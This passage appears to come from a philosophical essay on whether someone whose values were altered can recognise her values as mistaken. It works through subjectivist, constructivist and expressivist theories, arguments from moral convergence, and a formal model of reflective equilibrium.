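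An obvious alternative is to let **the agent's actual attitudes** determine the process. This suits subjectivism, but a person's attitudes can conflict about how to reflect as well as about what to value. Telling such a person to use the process she prefers is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it. It is also unclear why attitudes about processes should outrank the rest. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wants not to have that desire, but the second desire doesn't obviously have more authority just because it is about the first. Finally, nobody could be wrong to prefer the process she does. Someone who discovered that her preferred way of reflecting would make her give up a cherished value might sensibly begin to doubt that way of reflecting, but this version of the theory would give her no grounds to do so.

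That suggests using the process the agent would choose if she were idealised, but we then need to say how to idealise her. If we use whatever process she would choose once idealised, too many processes qualify. Brainwashing could make a person want nothing but paperclips and also regard the brainwashing as her enlightenment. Mara's thorough alteration passes the same test, since she now has an argument that it improved her. Subjectivists could demand more checking at each step, but any stopping point looks arbitrary. If ten copies of a person thought about each step for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think about it for longer and might catch something the ten had missed.

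### Hypothetical selves as advisers

Subjectivists can hope that all reasonable processes reach the same result, though whether they do is partly an empirical question. They can also tolerate some vagueness, as people do when they call someone bald without counting hairs. Carlsmith thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can call these things mistakes for him even if the selves disagree about much else. One reader suggested to him that people could proceed by small steps, first fixing whatever is most obviously wrong, such as danger or exhaustion, and then letting each improved self plan the next step. Carlsmith accepts this as a sensible way to decide whom to trust, but neither he nor the reader takes it to define what is valuable.

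Carlsmith thinks passivity is a deeper problem. Suppose a person should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has that information. If she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in her present situation. If she then asks what she would do, she finds that she would try to do what she should. Someone who only ever tries to match a standard outside herself now has nothing left to match and simply has to choose. Carlsmith concludes that such choices are necessary all along the way and that they partly create a person's values. When a friend was upset that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend didn't have to accept that self's authority.

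On the version he still favours, people can be wrong about the means to what they already value, and they can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers and defer to them as much as they choose. This avoids the circles but loses most of the theory's appeal as an answer to the old objection. Mara could take her former self as an adviser, and might then start treating dogs properly again, but she could equally well ignore her. If choosing creates the standard, it is hard to see what would make either choice a mistake.

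### Michael Smith's change of mind

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith had tried to keep an agent's idiosyncrasies out of the standard by requiring universal agreement. He began with desires that are immune to reasoned criticism. An agent has such desires if she knows how to get what she wants and the things she wants for their own sake form a general, coherent and unified set. Such sets can still differ widely, so he added agreement as a standard for desires, comparable to truth for beliefs. On this standard, something is desirable only if *everyone* whose desires were immune to criticism would want it.

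The agreement had to include all possible agents, not just actual ones. Suppose all living people wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree, but only because of how they happened to be made. Other possible creatures might all want something else. What was desirable would then vary between the two groups, which is the relativism he wanted to avoid.

He expected agreement because argument can change desires. A coherent person who comes to believe that something is desirable will tend to want it, and philosophers can give her reasons to change that belief. He thought that as religion lost influence and people became better at critical thinking, their beliefs about what was desirable would converge and their desires would follow.

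In 2024, Smith called this route a dead end. He accepts Kelly and McGrath's point that reflective equilibrium is only as good as the judgements it starts from, and illustrates it with two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon. Each tries hard to reach equilibrium, considers the other's premises, and finds reasons to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon ends up thinking, roughly, that people should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. Anyone who predicts that ideal reasoners would agree has to say which of these two, if either, is an ideal reasoner.

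Smith can't pick out ideal reasoners by saying that they start from premises that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because he defined the desirable as what ideal reasoners would agree in wanting. In 1994 he tried to exclude other reasoners by accusing them of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't explain what either fault was without assuming which conclusions were right. He isn't surprised that some readers took his book as an argument for error theory.

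His new argument begins with something that anyone who is thinking can know, rather than with moral judgements. She can know that she exists and is an agent, a being that has desires, learns how to satisfy them and acts accordingly. He borrows from Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing come with their own standard. Anyone who understands what a parasite is can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts, without approving of any of them. Agents too can be better or worse at what makes them agents. The best ones do what they have reason to do, and do it robustly, meaning that they would still have done it in somewhat different circumstances.

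Smith then asks what ideal agents would have to be like. A follower of Hume would say that an agent's reasons depend on an informed and coherent version of whatever desires she has at the time. Self-control makes her more robust. For example, the pain of a habitual pinch might stop her when she is about to act against her best judgement. But a young woman who wants only adventure may still ruin the health she will need for quite different aims at fifty, and other people may get in her way. The Humean can imagine an ideal world in which everyone's desires happen to fit together, but can't criticise anyone whose desires don't fit.

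So Smith proposes that ideal agents must have two further desires, and that anyone who lacks them is open to criticism. The first is that all agents have the capacities to learn how to get what they want and to get it. The second is not to interfere with anyone's use of these capacities, unless that person's aims involve interfering with someone else's. He calls these the desires to help and not to interfere. If an ideal agent somehow lost one of them, her self-control would still make her act as it required, and the other ideal agents around her would treat her in the same way. They would therefore act on their reasons more robustly than the Humean's ideal agents, and the theory needs no non-natural facts. Smith does not claim to have ruled out a better rival.

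This restores a more limited convergence, in which all possible ideal agents would share the two desires but could differ in their others. He no longer minds that these other desires are arbitrary, because they leave people free to choose how to live. The argument gives little guidance on how much helping should weigh against not interfering or against a person's own projects. He suggests that philosophers could return to reflective equilibrium, starting from the two desires instead of their most confident moral judgements, and that societies would have to settle much of what remained by agreeing on rules.

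The new starting point is much better protected against bad inputs, but the steps from it are open to question. A feeble parasite is a poor example of its kind, and this gives it no reason to do better. Agents do have reasons, but an agent could admit that she is less than ideal and ask why she should mind. It is also not obvious that the best theory of reasons is the one on which ideal agents act on their reasons most robustly. If agents had reason to do only very easy things, they would hardly ever fail to do what they had reason to do. Smith could answer that they would be using few of the capacities that make them agents. The move from the agent's own capacities to everybody's is harder to defend. An ideal agent needs other people not to obstruct her, but it doesn't clearly follow that she must want to help a creature that could never do her any good or harm.

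### Which Mara to idealise

After Mara's change, there are two people whom a subjectivist might idealise, the Mara of last month and the Mara of today.

The theory most naturally applies to an agent as she is now. After a thorough alteration, today's Mara could learn everything about dogs, remove every inconsistency and reflect for a year, and she might still be indifferent, in which case her indifference would not be a mistake. Subjectivism would therefore refute premise (3) for Alfred, whose values depend on an error about robots, but not for the thoroughly altered Mara, the case in which the objection seemed most worrying. After an isolated alteration, the result depends on the process. The rule that favoured Harriet's better wishes would remove Mara's indifference if she wishes that she still cared, but it would remove her wince if she wishes that she would stop wincing.

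Idealising the Mara of last month gives the answer most people want, since she would be horrified by what she has become. But it is hard to explain why her judgement should be decisive. If earlier selves always had authority over later ones, Clara, who now counts misleading true statements as dishonest, would have to defer to the Clara who saw nothing wrong with them, and last month's Mara would have to defer to herself at the age of five. A subjectivist could limit the earlier self's authority to cases where a change has made someone worse. But she would then need to identify those cases before she could choose which self to idealise, and the idealised self was supposed to be how she identified them.

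The subjectivist could avoid choosing between last month's Mara and today's by relativising value to times as well as to people, as Smith does when he sets out the Humean position. Leaving the dog untreated today is then undesirable relative to last month's Mara but not relative to today's. These claims are compatible, just as the salt can be to the left of the pepper for one diner and to the right for the diner opposite. But Mara has to decide today whether to treat the dog, and the theory gives her two verdicts without settling which she should act on.

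An idealised, fully informed Mara would know how her values had been changed, and she might distrust her indifference for that reason, as Betty would distrust her feeling. But as with Railton's test for intuitions, this would work only if she still cared, after the change, where her values came from.

Mara also seems well placed to take John Stuart Mill's test, which relies on the preferences of judges acquainted with both options, because she has lived both as someone who cares about animals and as someone who doesn't. But as with first kisses, she may have to be moved by a dog's pain again to know accurately what that was like, and she may have to stop being moved to know accurately what indifference is like. She would probably prefer caring if the process ended while she cared, but she might be glad of the quiet nights if it ended while she was indifferent.

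On Smith's new account, it doesn't matter which Mara we idealise. He counts kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks as agents because desires and simple beliefs about means explain their behaviour, so a dog must be one too. A broken leg and constant pain greatly reduce the dog's ability to get what it wants. Any ideal agent would want the dog to regain that ability, and Mara is open to criticism for not wanting this, whatever she valued last month. She could work this out from premises that would survive even a thorough change in her values, such as that she exists and acts, so the argument would give her an external check.

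Even if the argument succeeded, the reason to help would be rather weak. The desire to help is a desire for agents to have certain capacities, not to be comfortable, so it might do little for an old dog with a dull ache that can still reach its bowl and basket. The account also leaves the weights so vague that Mara could admit she has a reason to get up and treat the dog with the broken leg, but decide that her wish for a night's sleep outweighs it.

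## Constructivism and expressivism: standards drawn from the agent's own values

Idealising subjectivists measure an agent's values against those of an improved self whom she can never meet. Constructivists and expressivists think she can correct her values without this comparison. They deny premise (1), that correcting a mistaken state of mind requires an external check on it. For example, someone who notices that she has promised to be in two places at the same time on Saturday can tell from her own commitments alone that something has gone wrong. Constructivists think that all mistakes about values are mistakes by the person's own standards. Expressivists think that anyone who calls a value mistaken, whether her own or someone else's, is judging it by values she holds.

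### Street's Humean constructivism

Street, whose Darwinian dilemma was an argument against realism, holds that things are valuable because people value them. On her view, a person's value is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other values, meaning that it follows from those values and the non-normative facts. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) explains the theory in detail before arguing against it.

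Street imagines one creature that values only its survival and another that values only its own death. Neither value is correct or incorrect, because neither creature has a second value to test it against. But if the first creature mistakes a poisonous plant for food, it is wrong about what it has reason to do, while the second does have reason to eat the plant.

A creature with several values can also be wrong about one of them. Street's example is Alex, a smoker who has projects planned for his seventies and needs good health to complete them. By the standard of his own projects, he may be underestimating how much his health matters to him.

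Street wants to do without norms that are independent of a person's values, so she can't treat the rules for working out what follows from those values as independent norms. She therefore says that the rules are part of what valuing is, just as having a child is part of being a parent. Greif illustrates this with Joe, who thinks that he absolutely must be home before midnight, knows that only the last train will get him there, and thinks he has no reason at all to catch it. According to Street, Joe doesn't actually judge that he must be home, so he hasn't broken a rule.

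Greif argues that such rules have too little content to settle what follows when values conflict. Street advises starting with the values a person holds most strongly, because they are more fully her own. But a man who wants a long life more than he wants cigarettes, and who still reasons from his desire for cigarettes, is valuing something, even if he does it badly. Putting stronger values first therefore doesn't seem to be part of what valuing is, and Street would need some other norm to support it. It is also unclear how to weigh one strong value against several weaker ones. Greif imagines a closeted lesbian whose orientation conflicts with her religion, her fear of rejection and her moral disapproval of homosexuality, and doubts that anyone could work out from the concept of valuing which side is stronger.

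Mara's isolated alteration leaves her in a similar position. If her wince, her memories and her idea of herself as a kind person are together stronger than her new indifference, then the indifference does not withstand scrutiny and is a mistake, whether or not she ever notices. This improves on the earlier observation that a conflict shows only that Mara must change something, because the strength of her values now determines what. But it relies on the rule that Greif questions, and it could easily work against the dog's interests, since the wince would be the mistake if Mara's indifference were firm and only a faint trace of her old concern remained.

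After a thorough alteration, nothing in Mara's standpoint counts against her indifference, so by Street's standard it is not a mistake. Street also holds that a person's reasons depend on her own standpoint, not the speaker's. Two people can therefore disagree about what Mara has reason to do, since both are talking about the same standard. But on this view, a colleague who says that Mara has a reason to care about the dog for its own sake is saying something false.

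Street treats reasons for belief the same way, so the formulary gives Mara a reason to revise her belief about the dose only because her own standards of evidence support relying on it. She can still correct her belief because those standards survived her change.

### When a mistake becomes correct

Suppose that Alex knows his projects count against smoking, but says "To hell with it!" and never quits. Greif asks whether Alex is undervaluing his health or now cares less about it. If he cares less, he is no longer making a mistake. Greif knows of nothing in Street's theory that could distinguish betraying a value from changing it.

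Street could reply that people's values show in more than their behaviour. If Alex still saves for his projects, and a bad X-ray would horrify him, then he probably still values his health. Whether he does is a question about his psychology, and we can answer it without an independent norm. The reply is less helpful once the horror fades too. Mara might wrongly conclude that her wince is a meaningless reflex and train herself out of it. Her indifference would then no longer conflict with anything she values, so on Street's view it would count as correct, even though it began as a mistake that nobody fixed.

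Greif makes a more general version of this complaint. A person who reasons badly may discard a value she should have kept, and different conclusions will then follow from the values that remain. What she ought to do would therefore depend partly on her earlier errors. A constructivist can reply that people have to start from the values they have, however they came to have them. That is reasonable advice, but relying on it means giving up on criticising those values.

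Regret raises a related problem, which Greif develops from an argument by Gary Jaeger. A former member of the Ku Klux Klan regrets having joined. He learned no new facts about other racial groups when he left, and when he joined he had no commitment to kindness or equality strong enough to count decisively against his racism. On Street's view, he had no conclusive reason to stay out, so he is wrong to think now that he should have. He may still have excellent reasons to make amends, since those come from his present values.

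Greif thinks the same problem prevents people from judging who they ought to become, but this seems to go too far. Suppose that last month someone had offered Mara a drug that would thoroughly alter her values. She would have had a strong reason to refuse it, because she cared about dogs and could foresee that they would suffer. That reason would have come entirely from the standpoint she had then, and she could not have said that the altered Mara would be making a mistake. Street's kind of constructivism can therefore support resisting a change in one's values, but it gives the person no reason to undo the change once it is complete.

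### Coherent eccentrics

Street accepts that people with appalling values might be making no mistake. Allan Gibbard described an ideally coherent Caligula, who aims only to maximise other people's suffering. If he also has his facts right, then on Street's view he has most reason to torture people, though everybody else can have reasons of their own to stop him.

Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) also discusses Parfit's man who doesn't mind agony as long as it falls on a future Tuesday. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, she distinguishes two ways of imagining him. In the first, his indifference ends at midnight, when Tuesday comes and the agony is no longer in the future. He is then in conflict with himself, because on Monday he arranges an operation that he will desperately try to escape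 on Tuesday, almost as if another agent took over his body once a week.

Alternatively, he may stay indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that some bizarre evolutionary history detaches him from his pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. When we imagine Indy in detail, he seems very odd but not obviously irrational.

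The blog's reply is that Indy is not the man Parfit had in mind, because Parfit's example needs someone who cares about the day as such. Indy's pain feels different on Tuesdays, so he may care about that difference and not about the day. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. The blog's test for separating the two is to offer Indy a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, with the Tuesday suffering made to feel as it would on any other day, if necessary by brainwashing him into thinking it is Wednesday. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chose Tuesday he would no longer look reasonable.

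This is a good objection to using Indy to make the indifference seem less strange, but it doesn't show that a man who really cares about the day is mistaken by any standard Street recognises. She can accept that he is coherent, and that most people's horror at his choice comes from values he doesn't share. To do so, she has to give up the conviction that he has a reason to avoid the agony, which is about as firm as any moral conviction.

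In later work, Street has looked for a conclusion that every standpoint supports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), she suggests that ethics would be objective if all agents faced the same problem and morality were the best solution to it. The shared problem she proposes is attachment and loss, since anyone who values things can lose them. Drawing on Buddhist thought, she proposes that people can solve it by identifying with pure awareness, which has nothing to lose, and that this standpoint brings with it an ethics of compassion. If she is right, even the thoroughly changed Mara, who presumably dreads losing her friends and her practice, has a reason to become more compassionate. But Mara might ask why she should protect what she loves by adopting a point of view that is no longer particularly hers.

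### Korsgaard's argument from valuing anything at all

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, thinks that everyone who values anything is already committed to valuing humanity, by which she means the capacity to set oneself ends by reflection. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) relies on "practical identities", descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being an artist, a French citizen or somebody's lover. The argument is a regress that runs roughly as follows.

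1. People can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. They answer by appealing to a practical identity. Mara gets out of bed for an emergency because she is a vet.
3. They can question the identity too. If Mara asks why she should go on being a vet, she may answer that she promised her father to keep the practice going, but then she can ask why being a good daughter should matter.
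4. The questions stop at something she can't set aside while she is still looking for reasons. She needs some practical identity or other, because she is a reflective being who can't act without reasons. That need comes from her humanity.
5. All her other identities get their authority from this one. So if she takes any of them to give her reasons, she must value her humanity.
6. Other people have the same humanity, so she must value it in them as well.

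The argument needs only the premise that the person values something, so it would work whatever that person values. If it succeeds, Caligula is mistaken by his own standards, although he may never reflect well enough to realise it. A Mafioso who lives by a strict code of loyalty would be mistaken too, because he can't justify the code on principles that hold for everyone.

Many critics attack (5), pointing out that what makes a thing valuable need not be valuable itself, much as a murder depends on the murderer's having been born, though his birth was not a crime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard replies that some principles are constitutive of an activity, meaning that nobody can engage in the activity without being subject to them. A house has to provide shelter because that is what a house is for, and the standard needs no further support. She thinks that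 valuing humanity is similarly part of what it is to act for reasons. Other critics say that she assumes the value of humanity from the start, which would make her a realist.

Step (6) also needs defending, because Caligula might value his own humanity and nobody else's. Korsgaard answers that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so if his humanity gives him reasons, it also gives other people reasons, and their humanity gives him reasons. But it isn't obvious that someone who understands another person's reason has to share it.

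The greater difficulty for Mara is that humanity is the wrong value, because she stopped caring about dogs, not people, and dogs don't set themselves ends by reflection. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that when people treat their own comfort or health as worth pursuing, they value themselves simply as creatures for whom things can go well or badly, and that other animals are such creatures too. Mara would want a painkiller if she broke her leg. If wanting it commits her to the view that a creature's pain matters, she can recover her concern for dogs from her concern about her own pain, which almost any alteration to her values would leave in place.

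Mara could reply that her pain matters because a rational being has decided that it does, and that dogs can't make such decisions. Korsgaard answers that this confuses those who make moral laws with those the laws protect. Only rational beings can make laws, but they can make them on behalf of others. That seems right, but it shows only that Mara can include dogs without contradicting herself. Korsgaard needs the stronger claim that Mara can't consistently leave them out.

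### Why be an agent?

Enoch raised a different objection to views like Korsgaard's in his 2006 paper *Agency, Shmagency*. Even if anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing humanity, someone might not care whether she counts as an agent. She might be content to be a "shmagent", who does something very like acting but without the commitments. Similarly, a player who would rather make pretty patterns with chess pieces than try for checkmate can admit that he isn't playing chess. To criticise him, we would have to show that he has a reason to play chess, and Enoch thinks Korsgaard likewise has to show that people have a reason to be agents.

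David Velleman and Luca Ferrero have replied that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. A chess player can stop playing and do something else, but anything else he deliberately does is also an exercise of agency. Even asking whether there is a reason to be an agent means looking for reasons, which is what agents do. Matthew Silverstein concludes that nobody is ever in a position to need an answer to that question.

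Enoch answers that people don't acquire reasons to follow the rules of an activity just because they can't leave it. A prisoner forced to play chess for life might still see no point in winning. The defenders can reply that the prisoner doubts the point of winning while engaged in another activity, in which he looks for reasons, and that nobody can step outside agency to doubt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ferrero himself thinks that inescapability works best as a defence and does not establish a robust morality.

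This assessment seems fair, since Mara is already deliberating when she wonders whether to treat the dog, and so can't opt out of agency. But it also matters what agency involves. Hardly anyone could avoid having aims and choosing means to them, but these alone leave Caligula free to torture. If agency also involves respect for others, Caligula has a reason to stop, but he can more plausibly claim to be doing something other than exercising agency. Smith's argument from the desires of ideal agents faces the same difficulty.

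People must also be able to break constitutive rules. If anyone who ignored humanity failed to act at all, Caligula could not be a *bad* agent. Korsgaard answers that a person must be trying to follow the principles of practical reason to act at all, but she may follow them incompletely. On this account, Mara is a defective agent in the way that a house with a leaking roof is a defective house.

### Expressivism and moral mistakes

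Simon Blackburn defends a version of expressivism called quasi-realism. He starts with attitudes alone and tries to explain how people can still be entitled to talk about moral truth, knowledge and error. For instance, someone who says that cruelty would be wrong even if everybody approved of it sounds like a realist. Blackburn takes her to be expressing disapproval of cruelty that extends to situations in which everyone approves of it.

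The expressivist can therefore say, as Street can't, that the thoroughly altered Mara is wrong about the dog. When her colleague says this, he is judging her by his own values, and he doesn't have to show that anything in *her* standpoint supports him. Kantymir (2016) explains in *Varieties of Objectivity* that Blackburn counts a moral claim as objective if the speaker is "sensitive to the right aspects of the situation, and in the right way". Which aspects are the right ones is a moral question, and the colleague answers it by mentioning the dog's pain. Most people want the verdict that Mara is wrong, but she can use the same words to condemn her former self as sentimental.

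Self-doubt is harder for an expressivist to explain. If moral judgements don't describe anything, it is unclear what people are worried about when they say "I might be wrong". According to Blackburn, the speaker thinks an improved outlook would differ from her own. She may suspect that she is tired, badly informed or biased towards her friends, and that she would change her mind if she corrected this. Gibbard, who treats judgements about what to do as plans, can add that an undecided person has not yet ruled out some alternative plans.

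Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, thinks that this explains a good deal of ordinary moral doubt but leaves something out. Suppose that a value is *stable* if no improvement in a person's outlook would lead her to give it up. His argument then goes roughly like this:

1. To think that one of my own values is mistaken is to think that some improvement in my outlook would lead me to give it up.
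2. If the value is stable, no improvement would do that.
3. So I can't think that a value of mine is both stable and mistaken.
4. I can think this about other people, because I judge their values by mine, and theirs might survive every improvement in their outlooks and still be wrong.
5. So I have to regard everyone except myself as capable of fundamental moral error.

Nobody should accept (5) lightly, because it matters a great deal to someone in Mara's position. She might fear that she has been damaged so badly that no amount of information, imagination or calm would ever bring her back. If Egan is right, an expressivist can coherently have this fear about a colleague but not about herself. A realist can have it about herself, though she may have no way to find out whether it is justified. Someone who accepts (5) can still be wrong, and can still doubt any of her values, since people rarely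 know which of their values are stable.

Blackburn replied that a quasi-realist isn't committed to any such guarantee. The changes a person would accept as improvements may differ from those that really are improvements, and she can worry that she is too badly placed to recognise the real ones. This is a good answer if a stable value is one that survives every change its owner would welcome. But Egan's argument concerns changes that really are improvements, and the reply gives a person no reason to worry about a value that would survive all of those.

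An expressivist might do better to give up (1) and say that the improved outlook need not be one the speaker herself could reach. Mara could think that a wiser judge would condemn her indifference, even though no improvement would turn Mara into such a judge. Her doubt would express a willingness to defer to someone better than she could ever become. This lets the expressivist account for the fear of permanent damage, but Mara still has to use her own values to decide what makes a judge wise. If she thinks that wise people ignore animals' pain, she will expect the judge to agree with her.

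Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons instead defend accepting the asymmetry between oneself and others. They argue that doubts about fundamental error belong to metaethics and not to everyday moral talk, so quasi-realists don't have to reproduce them, and that the resulting attitude to other people is not objectionably smug. But someone who woke up indifferent to what she had loved the night before, and knew she had changed, could seriously raise such a doubt without having heard of metaethics, even though people seldom express these doubts explicitly.

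### Lenman on reflective equilibrium

In *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, Lenman (2015) answers Kelly and McGrath's objection to reflective equilibrium. He agrees that different starting points can lead to different equilibria, but thinks this is a serious problem only for realists, who want the method to discover facts that hold independently of anyone's concerns. Following Williams, he says the starting convictions are supposed to be *ours*, because we are looking for an ethical life for us.

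Lenman sees moral inquiry as a practical project in which people work out rules they can all accept and live by, more like seeking political agreement than doing science. He takes his conviction that murder is wrong to be, roughly, an unwillingness to accept any rules for his community that permit murder. Such an attitude is more like a desire than a belief. It has to fit with his other desires and survive scrutiny from himself and others, but it doesn't have to match a moral reality. Lenman calls this stability under reflection, and reflective equilibrium suits an expressivist because it tests for it.

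Lenman gives an example of an attitude that would fail. Someone finds it morally disturbing that a friend often cycles to work. She then learns that a hypnotist has made her feel disgust whenever she comes across the word "often", and she stops trusting the feeling. By contrast, Lenman's fondness for children survives his learning that he has it because he belongs to a species that raises a few young with great care. He also doesn't think that people should pursue coherence above all else. If coherence were all that mattered, it might be sensible to achieve it by becoming everything one now loathes. So after an isolated alteration, Mara can't justify getting rid of her wince merely by saying that she would be more consistent without it.

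Lenman also has to explain why reflection is better than other ways of changing people's minds, such as trial by combat, if none of them tracks an independent truth. He describes Ian, who at 13 bullies a boy called Mark and notices mainly whether Mark's reactions are funny. At 15, Ian cares how Mark felt and is ashamed. Lenman says that Ian has improved because he now attends to the right things, whereas the outcome of a fight depends on strength and skill. He admits that this answer is moralising. In his view, most of moral epistemology is part of ethics, because judging which ways of forming moral beliefs are good is a moral judgement.

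By that standard, Mara has become worse. She still notices that the dog is in pain, but she gives its pain no weight, just as the younger Ian gave none to Mark's distress. If the alteration was thorough, she will reply that a dog's pain deserves no weight, and Lenman can't appeal to anything more basic than the judgement she rejects. He thinks people do moral inquiry together, so he can ask her to defend her view to the people she lives with. Her neighbours may change her mind, or at least prevent her from setting the rules. But the dogs take no part in the discussion, and if Mara persuaded her neighbours, they might all agree to ignore animals' pain and still agree after much reflection.

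## Whether reflection from different starting points converges

Mara might persuade her neighbours to ignore animals' pain, but people elsewhere would start reflecting from other values. Suppose that everyone who reflected well and long enough would reach the same values, wherever they began. Then Mara would reach the same values whether she started from her altered values or the ones she held last month, so she could undo the change just by thinking, even if she didn't know it had happened.

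For Mara's purposes, it would be enough if reflection led to the same conclusions from her old values as from her new ones, even if Caligula reached different ones.

### Whether realists need convergence

Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), predicted that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, had reflected carefully on the arguments, and were free from distorting influences. This prediction was important to his view because he thought that people recognise moral truths by intuition, and it would be hard to believe they had this ability if they disagreed deeply even in these conditions. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan lists Parfit with Mackie, Williams and others who think that intractable moral disagreement would refute realism. Smith's requirement that all ideal agents agree belongs to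 the same tradition.

Nobody meets Parfit's conditions, so his prediction is hard to test. It is also unclear what counts as a distorting influence. Whatever changed Mara overnight probably counts as one. If so, she would not be a counterexample even if she reflected for years and stayed indifferent. But she would also be outside the group whose agreement Parfit predicted, so his prediction doesn't imply that reflection would restore her former values.

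McGrath argues in *Moral Realism without Convergence* (2010) that realists are committed only to trivial claims about convergence, for example that people who know every truth, including every moral truth, agree about morality. A more substantial claim would require a reason to think that rational people who know all the non-moral facts must also know the moral ones, and realism doesn't provide that reason. The man she and Kelly described, who thinks he must sometimes kill at random, reflects impeccably and is still badly wrong about a moral fact. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, likewise concludes that disagreement in itself counts for almost nothing against realism.

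Realists who give up convergence may still have to explain how people with very different moral views can disagree at all. *Normative realism* examines whether realists can explain this. If Mara and her colleague would still apply the word "wrong" differently after ideal reflection, they may be using it for different properties and talking past each other.

### Moral progress as evidence

Some realists think convergence is already under way. Michael Huemer makes the most ambitious case in a 2016 article that Hassan quotes at length. Over many centuries, and fastest in the last two, people in nearly every country have turned against slavery, torture, racial segregation and colonisation, and come to favour democracy and votes for women. Huemer thinks these changes all move towards liberalism, by which he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and resisting unwarranted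 violence. He thinks this happened because liberalism is correct. In his view, people can know some moral truths by reason, much as they know mathematics, and they have gradually overcome the biases that hid these truths from them.

An opponent could explain each change separately, for instance by saying that one country gave up slavery under foreign pressure and another for economic reasons. Huemer replies that it would then be a remarkable coincidence for so many changes to go in the same direction. He adds that anti-realists who would count a lack of convergence as evidence against realism must count convergence as evidence for it.

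Hassan accepts, for the sake of argument, that the trend is real, but points out that people can come to agree for reasons unconnected with truth, as Williams warned. In an experiment by M. A. Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. Their judgements of its movement differed widely at first, but converged once they had to describe what they saw to the group. People also give way to charming speakers. They may value agreement for its own sake, as football players need matching shirts but may not care much about the colour. Rulers can reward converts and tax everyone else, and the converts' grandchildren may sincerely hold the beliefs their grandparents adopted to save money.

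Agreement may even be a bad sign. Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, imagines thousands of philosophers who broadly agree for centuries on questions such as how to live. She thinks something must be wrong with such a community, though the fault may be something that accompanies the agreement, such as closed-mindedness, rather than the agreement itself.

These causes don't obviously explain why moral change has kept going in one direction. To explain that, Hassan turns to theories that trace many changes to a single cause. Nietzsche thought that equality and compassion spread because they protected the weak from the strong. If so, people would extend these values to new areas as they found better ways to get that protection. Shaun Nichols has proposed that norms survive better when they fit emotions that most people have. Both theories would explain the direction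 of change without appealing to coincidence or moral facts.

Hassan thinks that the mere possibility of such explanations defeats the argument from progress. That seems insufficient, because an argument to the best explanation fails only if some rival is about as good. Nichols himself complains that there are too many plausible stories about the origins of norms and too little historical evidence to choose between them. But Huemer also needs historical evidence, to show that good arguments changed people's values more than force, fashion and self-interest did.

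Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give further reasons for caution in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to agree about what makes the future good. People today got their values from the history they are judging, so they would be expected to approve of where it led. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be far more authoritarian. People in either world could also have looked back and seen progress.

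Even if the progress is genuine, whatever produced it may not produce more. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves, as Railton also stressed. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Factory farms did not exist in 1900. Hassan notes that support for animal rights has grown in recent decades, so the record is mixed. But it gives little reason to expect history to settle the two Maras' disagreement.

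### A formal model of reflection

Because history mixes reflection with so much else, some philosophers have tried to study reflection separately, on a computer. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a formal model of the method of reflective equilibrium. They start with a fixed pool of sentences about some topic, together with the negation of each sentence and the logical relations between them. An agent in the model has two things:

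- *Commitments* are the sentences that the agent accepts. They may not include both a sentence and its negation, but they may contradict each other in less obvious ways.
- A *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, which serve as principles. Its content is everything that follows from them.

Three measures, each between 0 and 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is.

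- *Account* is high when the theory's content matches the commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and a penalty of 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which the agent has no view.
- *Systematicity* is high when a few principles have many consequences. A theory with a single principle gets 1.
- *Faithfulness* is high when the agent has kept her initial commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each one that she has dropped or reversed, but none for adding new ones.

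To turn penalties into a measure of account or faithfulness, Beisbart and colleagues divide the total by the number of sentences in the pool (not counting negations), square the result and subtract it from 1. Systematicity is 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / size of content)². The overall score is a weighted sum:

score = (α_A × account) + (α_S × systematicity) + (α_F × faithfulness)

Baumberger and Brun describe reflective equilibrium as a stable balance between a "conservative" pull from the commitments a person began with and a "progressive" pull from her aims as an inquirer. In the formal model, faithfulness (weighted by α_F) provides the conservative pull, and systematicity (weighted by α_S) provides much of the progressive pull. These two weights and the third, α_A, add up to 1.

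The agent keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score, then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest score. She repeats these steps until neither changes anything, breaking ties at random. She always stops, because the pool is finite and the score never goes down. She is in *full* reflective equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher and her theory implies all of her commitments and nothing else.

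The process can stop without reaching full equilibrium. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting points in one small example. In 95% of runs it stopped at a combination with the highest possible score, and 75% of those were full equilibria.

### Mara in the model

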